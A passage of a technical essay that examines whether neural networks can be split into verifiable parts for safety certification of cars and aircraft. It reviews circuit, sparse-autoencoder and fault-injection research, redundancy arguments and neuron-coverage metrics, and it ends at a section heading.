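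Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, started from the function instead. They froze a trained network's weights and trained a mask to delete as many of them as possible while the remaining weights still performed one chosen task. They argue that neurons can simply pass signals along while the weights do the computing, so two functions can share neurons without sharing weights.

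One of their networks had to add two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, with separate inputs and outputs for each pair. A programmer would write one addition function and call it twice. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for an ordinary feed-forward network and for an LSTM, a type of recurrent network.

| Weights kept | Feed-forward, first pair | Feed-forward, second pair | LSTM, first pair | LSTM, second pair |
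|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Those needed for the first pair | 100 | 1 | 100 | 1 |
| All except those needed for the first pair | 20 | 94 | 2 | 100 |

The weights for the first sum pass the removal check almost perfectly in the LSTM. But the networks had learned addition twice, with separate weights for each sum. Repairing a fault in one adder would leave the other unchanged, and testing one would provide no information about the other. Csordás and colleagues also found elsewhere that networks tend to use different weights for different functions but don't reuse weights when the same function occurs twice.

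They also found weights in image classifiers that are used mainly for one class. When they removed the weights needed only for aeroplanes, the network misclassified aeroplanes as birds and ships, which also often appear against a blue background. Their method identifies different things from that of Hod and colleagues, whose results seem to conflict with theirs. A mask can select individual weights for a named class, while a clustering method has to divide whole neurons without information about the classes.

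A search that is free to select weights may find a subnetwork that can do a task without showing that the network does it that way. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) demonstrate this problem in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, using GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI. The task is to complete sentences such as "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a coin to" with the right name. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that carries out such a task. Chen and colleagues searched for one circuit, then searched again with a penalty for reusing its connections.

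The two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, each gave the right name every time when all other connections were set to zero. They shared only 96 connections, 4.1 per cent of their combined total without double counting. Removing the first circuit reduced accuracy to 46 per cent, about as good as guessing between the two names, even though 93 per cent of the second circuit's connections were still in place. Removing the second had almost the same effect. An engineer who had found only one circuit, whichever it was, could conclude from the removal check that it was the only part responsible for the task.

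The check can also miss a part's function. Chen and colleagues discuss earlier work on backup components, which do little in normal use but take over when researchers disable the main ones. Removing a part that has a backup may therefore do no visible damage.

### Checking a description

A requirement for a part must cover both the inputs that should activate it and the inputs that should not. Researchers who describe neurons often test only the first kind, by showing people the inputs that activate a neuron most strongly and asking whether the description fits. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) illustrates the problem with a neuron that responds to pets. The six test images show two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo, and the neuron responds to the dogs and the cat.

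| Description | Share of activating images that fit it | Share of fitting images that activate the neuron | Overlap of the two sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| Pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The usual test uses the first column of numbers, which can't distinguish "pet" from "animal", while the second column can't distinguish "pet" from "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues tried 18 measures on descriptions deliberately made too narrow or too broad, and only five reliably penalised both errors. For a part that detects stop signs, the description "road sign" would pass the first-column test, and a team that adopted it as a requirement would wrongly expect the part to respond to a yield sign.

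Much recent work looks for describable parts with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns to rewrite a layer's values as a sum of a few directions from a long list. It typically minimises

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|,

where x̂ is the reconstruction, zⱼ is the amount of direction j and λ sets the price of using more of them. In the example with two neurons, the values (1, 1) could mean a bus or a stop sign with a cyclist. If all directions have length 1, the bus costs 1.41λ and the combination costs 2λ, so the autoencoder prefers the bus. Ideally, it would list all three features separately, although the layer has only two neurons.

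To test whether such lists are correct, Korznikov and colleagues made synthetic data from features they had chosen. Each data point was a vector of 100 values combining about 20 of 3,200 feature directions, some of which appeared much more rarely than others. Four leading types of autoencoder explained 71 per cent of the data's variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best recovered 43 per cent. The recovered directions were almost all among the most frequent, which is a serious weakness if an engineer needs the part that responds to something rare, such as a sign half covered by snow.

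Nobody knows the true list of parts that a real language model uses, so Korznikov and colleagues compared ordinary autoencoders with versions that had some components fixed at or near random values. An automatic score for how well descriptions fit the components was 0.90 for the ordinary version and 0.87 for the partly random ones. A convincing description is therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found a part the network uses.

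Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) raise a further objection in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. Small autoencoders miss features that larger ones find, but many of the larger ones' features are combinations of features from a smaller one. No size gives a complete list of indivisible features. This matters less for a safety team than for a scientist, since a software unit doesn't have to be indivisible, but the team would have to justify the autoencoder size it chose.

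### Retraining with another seed

Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of autoencoders on the same layer of the same language model, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the random seed. They matched the features of the two autoencoders and counted a match as shared if both the incoming and the outgoing weights were similar (a cosine similarity of at least 0.7). The two autoencoders shared 42 per cent of their features in the small model Pythia 160M, and 30 per cent in the much larger Llama 3 8B, where the autoencoders were also larger. Many of the unshared features had good descriptions, including one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases.

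Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, report more favourable results. They trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2, and an average feature reappeared in about 75 per cent of the other runs. Most features reappeared either in nearly every run or in almost none. The stable features carried most of the information the model needs to predict the next word. The unstable ones mattered little individually and often responded to word fragments or punctuation.

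Taken together, the unstable features from one run still covered much the same region of the layer's possible values as those from another, but each run divided the region along different axes. A team could perhaps specify such a region as a part, though it would be harder to describe than a single feature. Gerasimov and colleagues also built autoencoders from features that recurred across runs, and these autoencoders reconstructed the layer almost as well as ordinary ones.

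The difference between 30 and 75 per cent is probably due partly to the models, the sizes of the autoencoders and the matching rules. But each experiment kept its language model fixed. The check is harder for a safety team that retrains its network, because the network's features may change as well as the autoencoder's description of them.

There is less evidence on retrained networks. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) summarises experiments on small mathematical tasks in which networks trained from different seeds always learned the same algorithm but represented it differently. It also describes work that tracked language models through training and found that individual components changed while the overall algorithm stayed stable. If this holds more widely, a team could reuse a part's requirement and test cases for the next release, but would have to locate the part again and repeat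 the tests.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) reports a method for finding circuits in image classifiers that gives similar results each time it is run. Across 40 runs on the same classifier with different search seeds, any two circuits found for the same class overlapped by more than 95 per cent, even for the least stable classes. This does not refute Chen and colleagues, who deliberately looked for alternative circuits, because a search can return the same circuit every time and still miss others that would work just as well.

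### Networks trained with sparse weights

If ordinary training mixes functions together, a different kind of training might keep them separate. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small language models to write Python code (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*). After every training step, they kept the largest weights in each layer's weight matrices and set the rest to zero. In the sparsest models, about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each neuron had few connections.

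They then looked for the smallest circuit for each of 20 simple tasks by fixing as many elements as possible at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models with similar overall performance. The model could still do a task when they kept only its circuit, but performance on the task collapsed when they removed only that circuit.

The circuit that closes a string with the right quotation mark has 12 elements and nine connections. One channel detects an opening quote, and another is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one. A later attention head, which moves information between positions in the text, carries this sign to the end of the string. The circuit's requirement can be stated completely in one sentence: close the string with the same kind of mark that opened it. But its four main components have 41 connections to the rest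 of the network and use only nine for this task, so changing a component could affect something else the network does.

In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) applied similar checks to single weights. They deleted a weight, recorded where in a text the model's predictions changed most, and asked another language model to describe those places as a short program. They then restored the weight only at the places that matched the description, and afterwards only at the places that did not.

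Suppose deleting a weight raises the model's error by 0.010. If restoring it where the text matches its description removes 0.008 of that increase, the recovery is 0.8. If restoring it everywhere else removes 0.001, the inverse is 0.1. The score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse. Here it is 0.8, so the weight passes the threshold of 0.75. The description must also match no more than half of the text, because otherwise the description "everywhere" would always pass.

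The table shows the percentage of non-zero weights that passed. "Dense" models are ordinary ones in which nearly all the weights are in use.

| Model | Text used to write the description | New text | Reliably, across ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (from Gao and colleagues) | 37.3 | 35.3 | 15.0 |
| Sparse, simple stories | 21.4 | 17.2 | 9.6 |
| Dense, simple stories | 13.2 | 9.0 | 1.5 |
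| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0 | 5.0 | 0.4 |

Sparse training clearly helps, most visibly under the strictest test, but at least 85 per cent of the working weights still lack a reliable short description. The last column also shows how misleading it is to test a description on the data that produced it, since 12 per cent of Pythia's weights would have passed when almost none should have.

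The computing power required is a bigger obstacle. Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much as dense models of similar ability, both in training and in use. They have also tried to link a sparse model to an existing dense one so that engineers could study the sparse model to understand the dense one. In that case, engineers who test the sparse circuit are again testing a different program from the one in the product.

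### Unfamiliar inputs

The new text in the last experiment came from the same source as the old. This is a fair test of whether a description is accurate, but it doesn't test whether the description holds in conditions that nobody sampled, which a car will eventually meet.

Csordás and colleagues ran a harder test with SCAN, a collection of commands such as "jump twice" that a network translates into moves. They trained the network on all kinds of commands, so it had every weight it needed. Then they trained a mask on a restricted set in which, for example, "jump" never appeared in combination with other words. With only the weights that the mask kept, the network did badly on the missing combinations, although they follow the same rules as the rest. In one network, the mask had removed almost half of the final-layer weights for the jump move. Likewise, if engineers use daytime images to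 identify the part of a network that recognizes stop signs, that part could lack weights that the full network uses at night.

Understanding a circuit can reveal such limits in advance. Another circuit that Gao and colleagues studied determines whether the model ends a Python list with one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages the signal over the preceding text. From this, they predicted that a long list would dilute the signal and make the model close too few brackets, and it did. Long lists also caused this error in dense models of similar ability. An engineer could turn this finding into a limit on the part's permitted input, which an interface description should contain. However, each of the three circuits they interpreted by hand took about a day, and they had chosen these circuits because they seemed simple.

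### Do deep networks have natural units?

Chen and colleagues conclude that circuits are real but never unique, so it is wrong to speak of a single mechanism behind a task. They argue mathematically that the number of possible circuits grows so fast with a network's size that several will usually do the same job. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, support this conclusion using networks small enough to check every candidate explanation. They found that several circuits reproduced the same behaviour and that a single circuit allowed several interpretations.

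The opposing view is that these results reflect ordinary training and imperfect tools. The best evidence for this view is the small circuits of Gao and colleagues and the features that kept reappearing in the GPT-2 experiments. Even if networks have no natural units, developers could still try to train them to have artificial ones, like the software unit `brake_request`, which works well even though it isn't a natural division of a braking system.

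To test whether training can produce stable parts, a team could train the same sparse network with ten seeds, find the circuit for each task, and use Chen and colleagues' search to look for alternatives. If the circuits matched after correcting for order and scale, and the search found no alternatives with little overlap, this would be strong evidence that it can. If each seed gave a different circuit, or each network contained several for the same task, even very favourable training would have failed to produce stable parts.

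For a safety case, the optimists would also have to show that the parts survive retraining on slightly different data, that their descriptions hold in new conditions, and that the network is still accurate enough to use. The pessimists' case would be much stronger if networks designed to have separable parts kept failing these tests, since most of their evidence comes from ordinary networks. For ordinary networks, I think the pessimists are ahead.

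## Analysing failures part by part

Engineers can analyse how a part fails even if it doesn't qualify as a software unit. For example, they don't need a complete requirement for a backbone to ask what happens when it fails, but they will have to repeat the analysis if retraining produces a different backbone.

### Failure tables and fault trees

ISO 26262 requires developers to analyse how faults could lead to harm. In one common method, failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA), engineers go through the units and list the ways each could fail, what each failure would do to the vehicle, how the system would detect it, and which measure would prevent it or limit the harm. For example, `brake_request` could return False while the driver is braking, and the car would then not slow down. A separate check that compares the pedal position with the brake pressure could detect this failure.

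A fault tree starts with a harmful event, such as "the car does not slow when the driver brakes", and works down through its possible causes, which are linked by gates. Any one cause is enough under an OR gate, while all the causes must occur together under an AND gate. The lowest level consists of failures of single units or hardware parts. If these failures are rare, engineers can add their probabilities at an OR gate to get an approximate total. At an AND gate they multiply the probabilities, which is correct only if the failures are independent.

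For a camera network with a backbone, a pedestrian head and a lane head, an FMEA might include these rows:

| Part | Failure mode | Effect | Detection | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backbone | A memory fault changes a weight | Both heads may fail at once | Checksum; test image with known outputs | Error-correcting memory |
| Backbone | Faint shapes disappear in fog | The car misses pedestrians and lane markings together | Comparison with radar | Foggy training images; lower speed in fog |
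| Pedestrian head | Misses a pedestrian | The car does not brake | Comparison with radar | Separate emergency braking |
| Pedestrian head | Reports a pedestrian who isn't there | The car brakes for no reason | Object appears in only one frame | Require several frames before braking |
| Lane head | Places a marking too far to the left | The car drifts out of its lane | Comparison with a map | Limit on steering; warning to the driver |

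An engineer could write the rows for the heads from a list of the network's outputs alone. The backbone rows show that one fault can disable both functions at once. They are also the hardest to complete. A checksum detects a changed weight, but without a specification for the backbone's outputs, no check of the backbone alone would show that it has missed a pedestrian in the fog.

*A Hierarchical HAZOP-Like Safety Analysis for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Qi, Ryan Conmy and colleagues, 2022) applies a similar analysis to an underwater vehicle that uses a YOLO detector to find its dock. In HAZOP (hazard and operability analysis), a method from the chemical industry, experts combine guide words such as "no", "less" or "wrong" with each element of a system to think of ways it could deviate from its design. In networks of up to five layers, each layer is an element, while larger networks are grouped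 into blocks. The detector has two blocks, feature extraction and object detection, which correspond roughly to a backbone and a head.

The paper includes six table rows for feature extraction, with causes such as too few layers, an unsuitable kernel size or too high a learning rate. Three rows list the consequence only as "wrong outputs", and the others list lost image information or neurons that stop responding. All the causes are design or training choices, so the remedies mostly apply to the next version of the network. Qi and colleagues don't test whether their method finds more hazards than an analysis of the whole detector would.

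### Does every fault end in the same failure?

Salay and colleagues accept that machine learning has faults of its own, for example in the network's layout, the learning algorithm or the training set. But they argue that such a fault can only increase the error rate, so there is only one type of failure, an incorrect output for some input. They conclude that engineers can analyse the failures of an ML component as they would those of a programmed one. A sceptic could go further and argue that if every row of the table ends in "wrong output", a team learns nothing from the table that they couldn't learn by testing the whole network.

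This further step doesn't follow. `brake_request`, too, can fail only by returning a wrong value, but engineers still analyse programs unit by unit to learn which units to protect and which failures will occur together.

"Wrong output" also covers failures with very different consequences. *Hardware faults that matter* (2022), a study from Intel Labs, reports that changing a single bit in an object detector can create well over 100 false objects in an image or remove about 90 per cent of the correct detections. If a bit is permanently stuck at 1, false objects can persist through a whole sequence of images, and the car could mistake them for real ones. A check like the one in the table, which requires an object to appear in several frames, would not filter them out.

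However, a tester could list missing objects and false objects without opening the network. Looking inside is worthwhile only if it shows where faults do the most damage or which outputs fail together.

### Removing one filter at a time

Diviš and Hrúz (2021), in *Neural Criticality*, look for single points of failure. Their method sets all the weights of one convolutional filter to zero, runs the network on a test image and repeats this for every filter. If the network still chooses the right class, the filter's criticality is the loss of confidence. A drop from 0.9 to 0.7 therefore counts as 0.2. If the network chooses a wrong class with a confidence w below 0.5, the criticality is

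1 / (1 − w),

so a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.4 counts as 1.67. A wrong answer with a confidence of at least 0.5 counts as 2, the maximum.

Diviš and Hrúz tested four image classifiers on street signs and mountain bikes, with 150 images of each. In MobileNetV2 and EfficientNetB0, removing a single filter could change the predicted class. The most critical filters were mostly in early projection layers, which compress many channels into a few. When they went through MobileNetV2's filters from most to least critical, average accuracy reached 0.8 only at about the fiftieth filter. Removing any of the 20 most critical filters in VGG16 or ResNet50V2 had little effect.

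This information, which a black-box test would not provide, leads directly to a measure for the table. Diviš and Hrúz suggest storing the weights twice in memory and comparing the copies. A team with little spare memory could do this only for the critical filters.

The experiment is narrow, though. It used only images that the intact network classified with confidence above 0.8, so the results don't cover difficult images. Real memory faults also rarely set exactly one filter to zero. The score is the same for every confident mistake, whether the network takes a mountain bike for another kind of bicycle or for a tree. Like any removal check, the method can miss components that have a backup.

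### Flipping bits layer by layer

Fault injection can imitate hardware faults more closely. Radiation or electrical noise occasionally flips a bit in a chip, and the effect depends on which bit flips and on the number stored. In the usual 32-bit format, bit 30 is the highest bit of the exponent. Flipping it turns 0.5 into about 1.7 × 10³⁸, but turns 2 into 0. Flipping bit 0 changes 0.5 by less than a ten-millionth.

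Trying every flip takes too long for most networks, so researchers inject a sample. Bires, Traiola and colleagues (2026), in *TreeFI*, use the dependence on the stored number to make the sample smaller. For each layer and bit position, they divide the values that occur in normal operation into ranges in which a flip has a similar effect on the number. They inject more faults into ranges that are common or whose effect is hard to predict, and count how often the network's first choice changes. The estimated failure rate is

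p = W₁p₁ + W₂p₂ + … + Wₖpₖ,

where W is the share of values in a range and p with an index is the failure rate measured there. If 90 per cent of values lie in a range where flips do nothing and 10 per cent in a range where half the flips change the prediction, the rate is 5 per cent.

For the values passed between layers in ResNet8, a small image classifier, the method needed 34,934 injections and 28 minutes. An earlier sampling method needed 740,354 injections and more than seven hours, and a complete test took 9,437,184 injections. The average errors against the complete test were within the target of one percentage point, and the sample showed the same weak points, with the first three layers and bit 30 the most vulnerable. On a larger network, DeiT-Tiny, the same kind of analysis took 6 hours and 42 minutes.

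An engineer can use these rates at the bottom of a fault tree. Suppose the hardware flips a bit in one layer once in a million hours of driving, and 2 per cent of such flips change the prediction. That layer then causes one changed prediction in 50 million hours. A black-box test could not show how many changed predictions come from that layer.

The estimates assume that a hardware fault flips one bit at a time. Bires and colleagues explicitly leave open how realistic this is, since real faults can affect several bits. They studied only classifiers and counted any changed prediction as a failure, including harmless ones. Their networks used 32-bit numbers, and they expect the method to work for quantised networks too but have not tested it.

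A layer's average can also hide dangerous cases. *Adaptive Soft Error Protection for Neural Network Processing* (2024) finds that vulnerability varies strongly between inputs, and some images are extremely sensitive to flipped bits. Protecting only the layers with the highest average rates could leave the network exposed on those images.

The clearest evidence on backbones comes from an attack described in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization* (2025), which flips the signs of a few chosen weights. One test changed only the backbone of Mask R-CNN, a network that draws boxes around objects and marks their outlines. One flipped sign reduced the accuracy score for boxes from 0.38 to 0.01, and two reduced it to zero. In a version of YOLO that performs both tasks, one or two flips reduced performance on each by more than 77 per cent. A random fault would rarely hit such a weight,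 so these numbers are a worst case and can't serve as failure rates. They do show that the first row of the table is realistic, because a single corrupted weight in a backbone can ruin several outputs at once.

The sceptic is therefore wrong about hardware faults, but the objection is much stronger for mistakes learned in training. If the training images contained no wheelchair users, the network may overlook them even though every weight is exactly as training left it. Injecting faults will not reveal this mistake, but testing the whole network with pictures of wheelchair users would.

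### Tracing requirements to neurons

If engineers knew which neurons served which requirement, they could tell which requirement a damaged neuron put at risk. *Neural Networks for Safety-Critical Applications* (Cheng, Diehl and colleagues, 2017) proposes a similar mapping, which links each neuron to the condition, or feature, that activates it. For networks, this would replace tracing code to requirements, which standards call for partly so that reviewers can understand the code.

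Cheng and colleagues' case study was a network that suggests when a car on a motorway should change lanes or accelerate. Its 84 inputs describe the car's speed, the nearest vehicles and the road. Many of these inputs have plain meanings, so neurons should be easier to describe here than in a camera network. Even so, they report that techniques such as deconvolution, which traces a neuron's activity back to the input, made the network only partly understandable. They don't say how many neurons they labelled.

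A year later, Aravantinos and Diehl (2018) argued against tracing at this level in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*. They think developers use deep networks precisely when nobody can break a requirement down into smaller ones. If engineers could divide pedestrian detection into sub-problems, they could program it directly. A tool could link each weight to the training examples that influenced it most, but a reviewer would not understand the links, because nobody can interpret the role of a single neuron.

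Aravantinos and Diehl would rather trace things that people decide. A requirement to recognise obstacles in towns would lead to a list of situations, such as one-way streets and roundabouts, and each training image would belong to one of them. Developers would also trace each version of the network to the previous one and record a score that shows the improvement. Aravantinos and Diehl admit that a developer could cheat by hiding failed attempts. The SAFECOMP conference rejected the paper in 2019, and one reviewer objected that the list of situations gives no confidence that the trained network will meet its requirements.

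For failure analysis, a team may not need to know what a neuron means. It can sort its test images by requirement, run the removal check on each part and record which requirements' tests fail. If damaging one layer makes the network miss half-hidden stop signs but leaves everything else intact, the team has linked that layer to a requirement. Neurons may not keep their meaning after retraining, so the team would have to repeat the experiment for every release. A computer can do this unsupervised, whereas somebody has to check neuron labels by hand.

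### Two heads that share a backbone

Looking inside a network matters most when a team claims redundancy. Suppose a network has two heads for detecting the same pedestrians, one that draws boxes and one that labels pixels, and the car brakes if either detects a pedestrian. Suppose also, for illustration, that each head misses a pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000. If the misses were independent, both heads would miss the pedestrian in one frame out of 1,000,000.

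Now suppose that a tenth of each head's misses arise in the backbone and therefore affect both. The joint rate becomes

P(both miss) = 0.1 × 0.001 + (0.9 × 0.001)² = 0.0001 + 0.00000081 ≈ 0.0001,

or about 1 in 10,000, which is 100 times higher. A fault tree that includes only the heads has a single AND gate and gives the reassuring answer. Adding the backbone as a part puts an OR gate above it, because a failure of the backbone is enough on its own. Better heads would hardly help. If the developers halved the misses that arise in the heads, the joint rate would still be about 1 in 10,000. Even if only one miss in 100 came from the backbone, the joint rate would be 11 times higher than under independence.

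The difference affects how much work the standard requires. Through ASIL decomposition, ISO 26262 lets developers meet an ASIL D requirement with two redundant elements, each developed under a less demanding process such as ASIL B's, provided the elements are sufficiently independent. Independence rules out both common-cause failures and cascading failures, in which one element's failure triggers the other's. Freedom from interference is a weaker condition that rules out only cascading failures.

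The two heads may well be free from interference, since neither sends anything to the other and the operating system can protect each one's memory and computing time. But they are not independent, because both rely on the backbone. Developers therefore can't use the two heads to lower the ASIL of the backbone, which is usually the larger part of the network.

Training can also cause interference. Suppose the developers add a head that finds free parking spaces and has no safety requirement. In operation, it can't change the output of the pedestrian head. But if they train all the heads together, training will adjust the backbone's weights to reduce errors about parking spaces, which could make pedestrian detection worse. Freezing the backbone while training the new head prevents this.

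ISO 26262 highly recommends independent parallel redundancy for handling errors in ASIL D software. Salay and colleagues suggest applying this to pedestrian recognition by using different models with different training sets, so that disagreement between the models reveals a possible failure.

### Two dissimilar networks for runway signs

Dmitriev, Schumann and colleagues apply this idea in *Runway Sign Classifier*. They upgraded their system for reading airport signs from level D to level C by adding a second network to the original and connecting both to a monitor. Each network needs only level D because the monitor is supposed to catch its errors.

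| | First network | Second network |
|---|---|---|
| Design | YOLO v2, which finds and labels signs in one stage | Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions and then labels them |
| Backbone | 19 layers | 50 layers |
| Training images | FlightGear simulator | X-Plane simulator |
| Software | MATLAB | Python |

Different people developed the two networks, and the requirements call for different hardware and separate verification. The monitor passes on the first network's result only if both networks report the same type of sign in roughly the same place. It divides the area that the two boxes share by the total area they cover, and this ratio must be at least 0.32. Two boxes of equal size therefore meet this limit if they share just under half their area. Dmitriev and colleagues chose the limit so that the monitor would reject few enough results to keep the system available more than 95 per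 cent of the time. They don't derive it from a target for how many wrong results may pass.

They examined 23 objectives that the aviation standards add at level C. They met 14 directly and covered four, on testing the executable code, by testing the models instead. They justified the remaining five by pointing to the two networks and the monitor. These five include the objectives that are hardest to meet for neural networks, such as tracing the trained models to requirements and measuring structural coverage. Using the architecture in place of this evidence therefore depends on the claim that the two networks rarely make the same mistake.

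They give no figure for how often both networks overlook a sign or give it the same wrong label. In those cases the networks agree, so the monitor has no disagreement to detect. They point to the distribution of box overlaps, but that only shows how differently the networks place their boxes.

The networks also have more in common than the table shows. Both receive images from the same forward-facing camera. The data requirements specify the same three airports, distances and weather conditions for both datasets, and both datasets come largely from simulators. If neither simulator reproduces the glare of wet tarmac, both networks may fail on it. The dissimilar designs are sensible protection against programming errors and corrupted weights, but they are much weaker evidence that the networks won't fail on the same difficult images.

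### What would show that two networks fail independently?

Separate networks can fail together even when they share no software. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (Zhao, Banks and colleagues, 2020) points out that an input that is hard for one of two redundant channels is likely to be hard for the other. The paper describes deriving a reliability target for each channel from the target for the pair as an open challenge.

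Suppose, again for illustration, that low sun makes one frame in 100 difficult. Each network misses the sign in 9 per cent of these frames and in 0.01 per cent of the others, so its overall miss rate is about 1 in 1,000. Even if the misses are independent within each group of frames, the joint rate is

0.01 × 0.09² + 0.99 × 0.0001² ≈ 0.00008,

or about 1 in 12,000. This is almost as bad as the example with the shared backbone, although these networks have no part in common.

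The most direct way to check whether the two networks fail independently is to run both on the same labelled images and count the joint misses. With 100,000 frames and individual miss rates of 1 in 1,000, we would expect 0.1 joint misses if the failures were independent, so ten would clearly refute independence. The test images have to include many difficult ones, and the team should report the count for each condition separately. The team should also inject faults into whatever the networks share, such as the camera, the pre-processing or the power supply.

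Refuting independence takes much less testing than proving it. If a test of n independent frames finds no joint miss, engineers can claim with 95 per cent confidence that the joint rate is below about 3/n. A claim of 1 in 1,000,000 therefore needs about 3,000,000 frames without a joint miss, while 100,000 frames support a claim of only about 1 in 33,000. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so they don't count as independent tests, and 100,000 frames at 30 frames a second cover less than an hour of driving.

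## Measuring test coverage for the chosen unit

Counting joint misses is useful only if the test images are varied enough to cause some. In ordinary software, structural coverage helps testers notice what they have not tested, and researchers have proposed many equivalents for neural networks. These measures are based on different things, such as branches of the inference code, neurons, pairs of neurons or the spread of values in a layer. The same tests can therefore score 100 per cent on one measure and almost zero on another.

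### Coverage of the sensor network

The network that compares two sensor readings, with h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁) and y = h₁ + h₂, needs code for ReLU:

```
def relu(u):
    v = 0
    if u > 0:
        v = u
    return v
```

If the program uses this one function for both neurons, the single input (1, 0) gives full statement and branch coverage, because the program calls the function once with 1 and once with −1, which takes it through both branches. A code generator might instead write a separate copy of the function for each neuron, and that program would compute the same outputs from the same weights. But the same test would then take only two of the four branches, because the copy for h₁ receives only the 1 and the copy for h₂ only the −1. The input (0, 1) takes the other two.

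If a tester counts neurons, the input (1, 0) covers one of the two hidden neurons, because h₂ stays at zero. The tester could instead count activation patterns, the sets of neurons that are above zero together. This network has only three: h₁ alone, h₂ alone, and neither (when the readings are equal). The two neurons can't both be active, because x₁ would have to be both larger and smaller than x₂.

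| What the tester counts | Covered by (1, 0) | Covered by (1, 0) and (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Branches, one shared ReLU function | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Branches, one ReLU function per neuron | 2 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| Hidden neurons above zero | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Possible activation patterns | 1 of 3 | 2 of 3 |

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) reports the same gap in much larger networks. For most of the systems tested, one random input ran all the code but activated fewer than 10 per cent of the neurons. Full branch coverage of the inference code therefore provides almost no evidence about the weights.

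Full neuron coverage isn't strong evidence either. Suppose training had set the weight from x₂ to h₁ to −3 instead of −1, so that h₁ = max(0, x₁ − 3x₂). The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) still give the correct output of 1 and together activate both neurons. But for (1, 0.5), both neurons output 0, so the network outputs 0 instead of 0.5. Adding the test (0.5, 0.5) covers the last activation pattern but doesn't reveal the fault, because the faulty network correctly outputs 0 for it.

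Ordinary code has this weakness too. If a programmer typed `x1 - 3 * x2`, the same tests would pass with full branch coverage, but a reviewer would probably ask where the 3 came from. In a trained network, nobody can explain any of the numbers, and wrong numbers are the main fault testers look for.

### Counting neurons

Pei and colleagues introduced neuron coverage. For a set of tests T and a network with N neurons, it is

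NC(T) = (number of neurons n with out(n, x) > t for at least one x in T) / N,

where out(n, x) is the neuron's output for input x and t is a threshold, for example 0. (The formula printed in the paper has "for all x" by mistake. Taken literally, it would give the two tests of the sensor network a coverage of zero, because each neuron is inactive in one of them.)

The coverage result depends on details that don't affect what the network computes. Rescaling h₁, as described earlier, leaves the network's output unchanged but can lift the neuron above a threshold such as 0.75. In the version of the network with neurons g₁ and g₂, the input (0.2, 0.5) puts both neurons above zero, so this single test gives full neuron coverage. The same test covers only half of the original network's neurons, although the two networks compute the same function for every permitted input.

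Neuron coverage depends on what is counted as a neuron. Pei and colleagues list 52 neurons for LeNet-1, a small network that recognizes handwritten digits. A single 5×5 kernel moved across a 28×28 image produces 576 values, so the figure of 52 makes sense only if each neuron is a whole channel. A channel may then count as covered even if most positions in it have never been active.

Whether a neuron has exceeded a threshold once is a crude question, and Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues (2018), in *DeepGauge*, proposed finer ones. They first run the training data through the network and record the lowest and highest value of each neuron. They then define five measures:

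| Measure | What the tester counts | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| k-multisection neuron coverage | S: sections reached, after dividing each neuron's recorded range into k equal sections | S / (k · N) |
| Neuron boundary coverage | U and L: neurons that exceed their recorded maximum or fall below their recorded minimum | (U + L) / (2N) |
| Strong neuron activation coverage | U alone | U / N |
| Top-k neuron coverage | A: neurons that are among the k most active in their layer for at least one test | A / N |
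| Top-k neuron patterns | Different combinations of the k most active neurons across all layers | A count, without a maximum of 100 per cent |

All five still treat the neuron or a set of neurons as the unit. In the sensor network, the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) reach the lowest and highest sections of each neuron, which is 20 per cent coverage with ten sections. A tester could cover the other sections with inputs such as (0.15, 0) and (0.25, 0), and the same inputs with the readings swapped. But one reading is zero in all these tests, so they would never reveal the wrong weight of −3. To find it, a tester has to combine two non-zero readings, but has no reason to do so when coverage is measured for each neuron separately.

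Some networks cannot reach full boundary coverage. A ReLU neuron that output zero for at least one training input can never fall below its recorded minimum, so a network made only of such neurons cannot score above 50 per cent. Ordinary tests may also score zero if the training data already span the permitted range.

Ma and colleagues tested their measures with adversarial images, which an algorithm alters slightly to make a network misclassify them. With 10,000 sections per neuron, the 10,000 standard test images covered 39.7 per cent of the sections in LeNet-4, a somewhat larger digit-recognition network. Adding 10,000 adversarial images raised this to 52.3 per cent and raised strong neuron activation coverage from 13.5 to 27.7 per cent. Ma and colleagues take these increases as a sign that higher coverage may mean a better chance of finding defects.

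The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the adversarial images, because it also doubles the number of tests, and adding images can never lower these measures. Another 10,000 ordinary digits would have been a useful control. The problem is clearest in the count of top-k patterns. In both of the large photograph networks tested, 5,000 photographs produced 4,999 patterns even with k set to 1, so the measure was effectively counting photographs.

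### MC/DC for pairs of neurons

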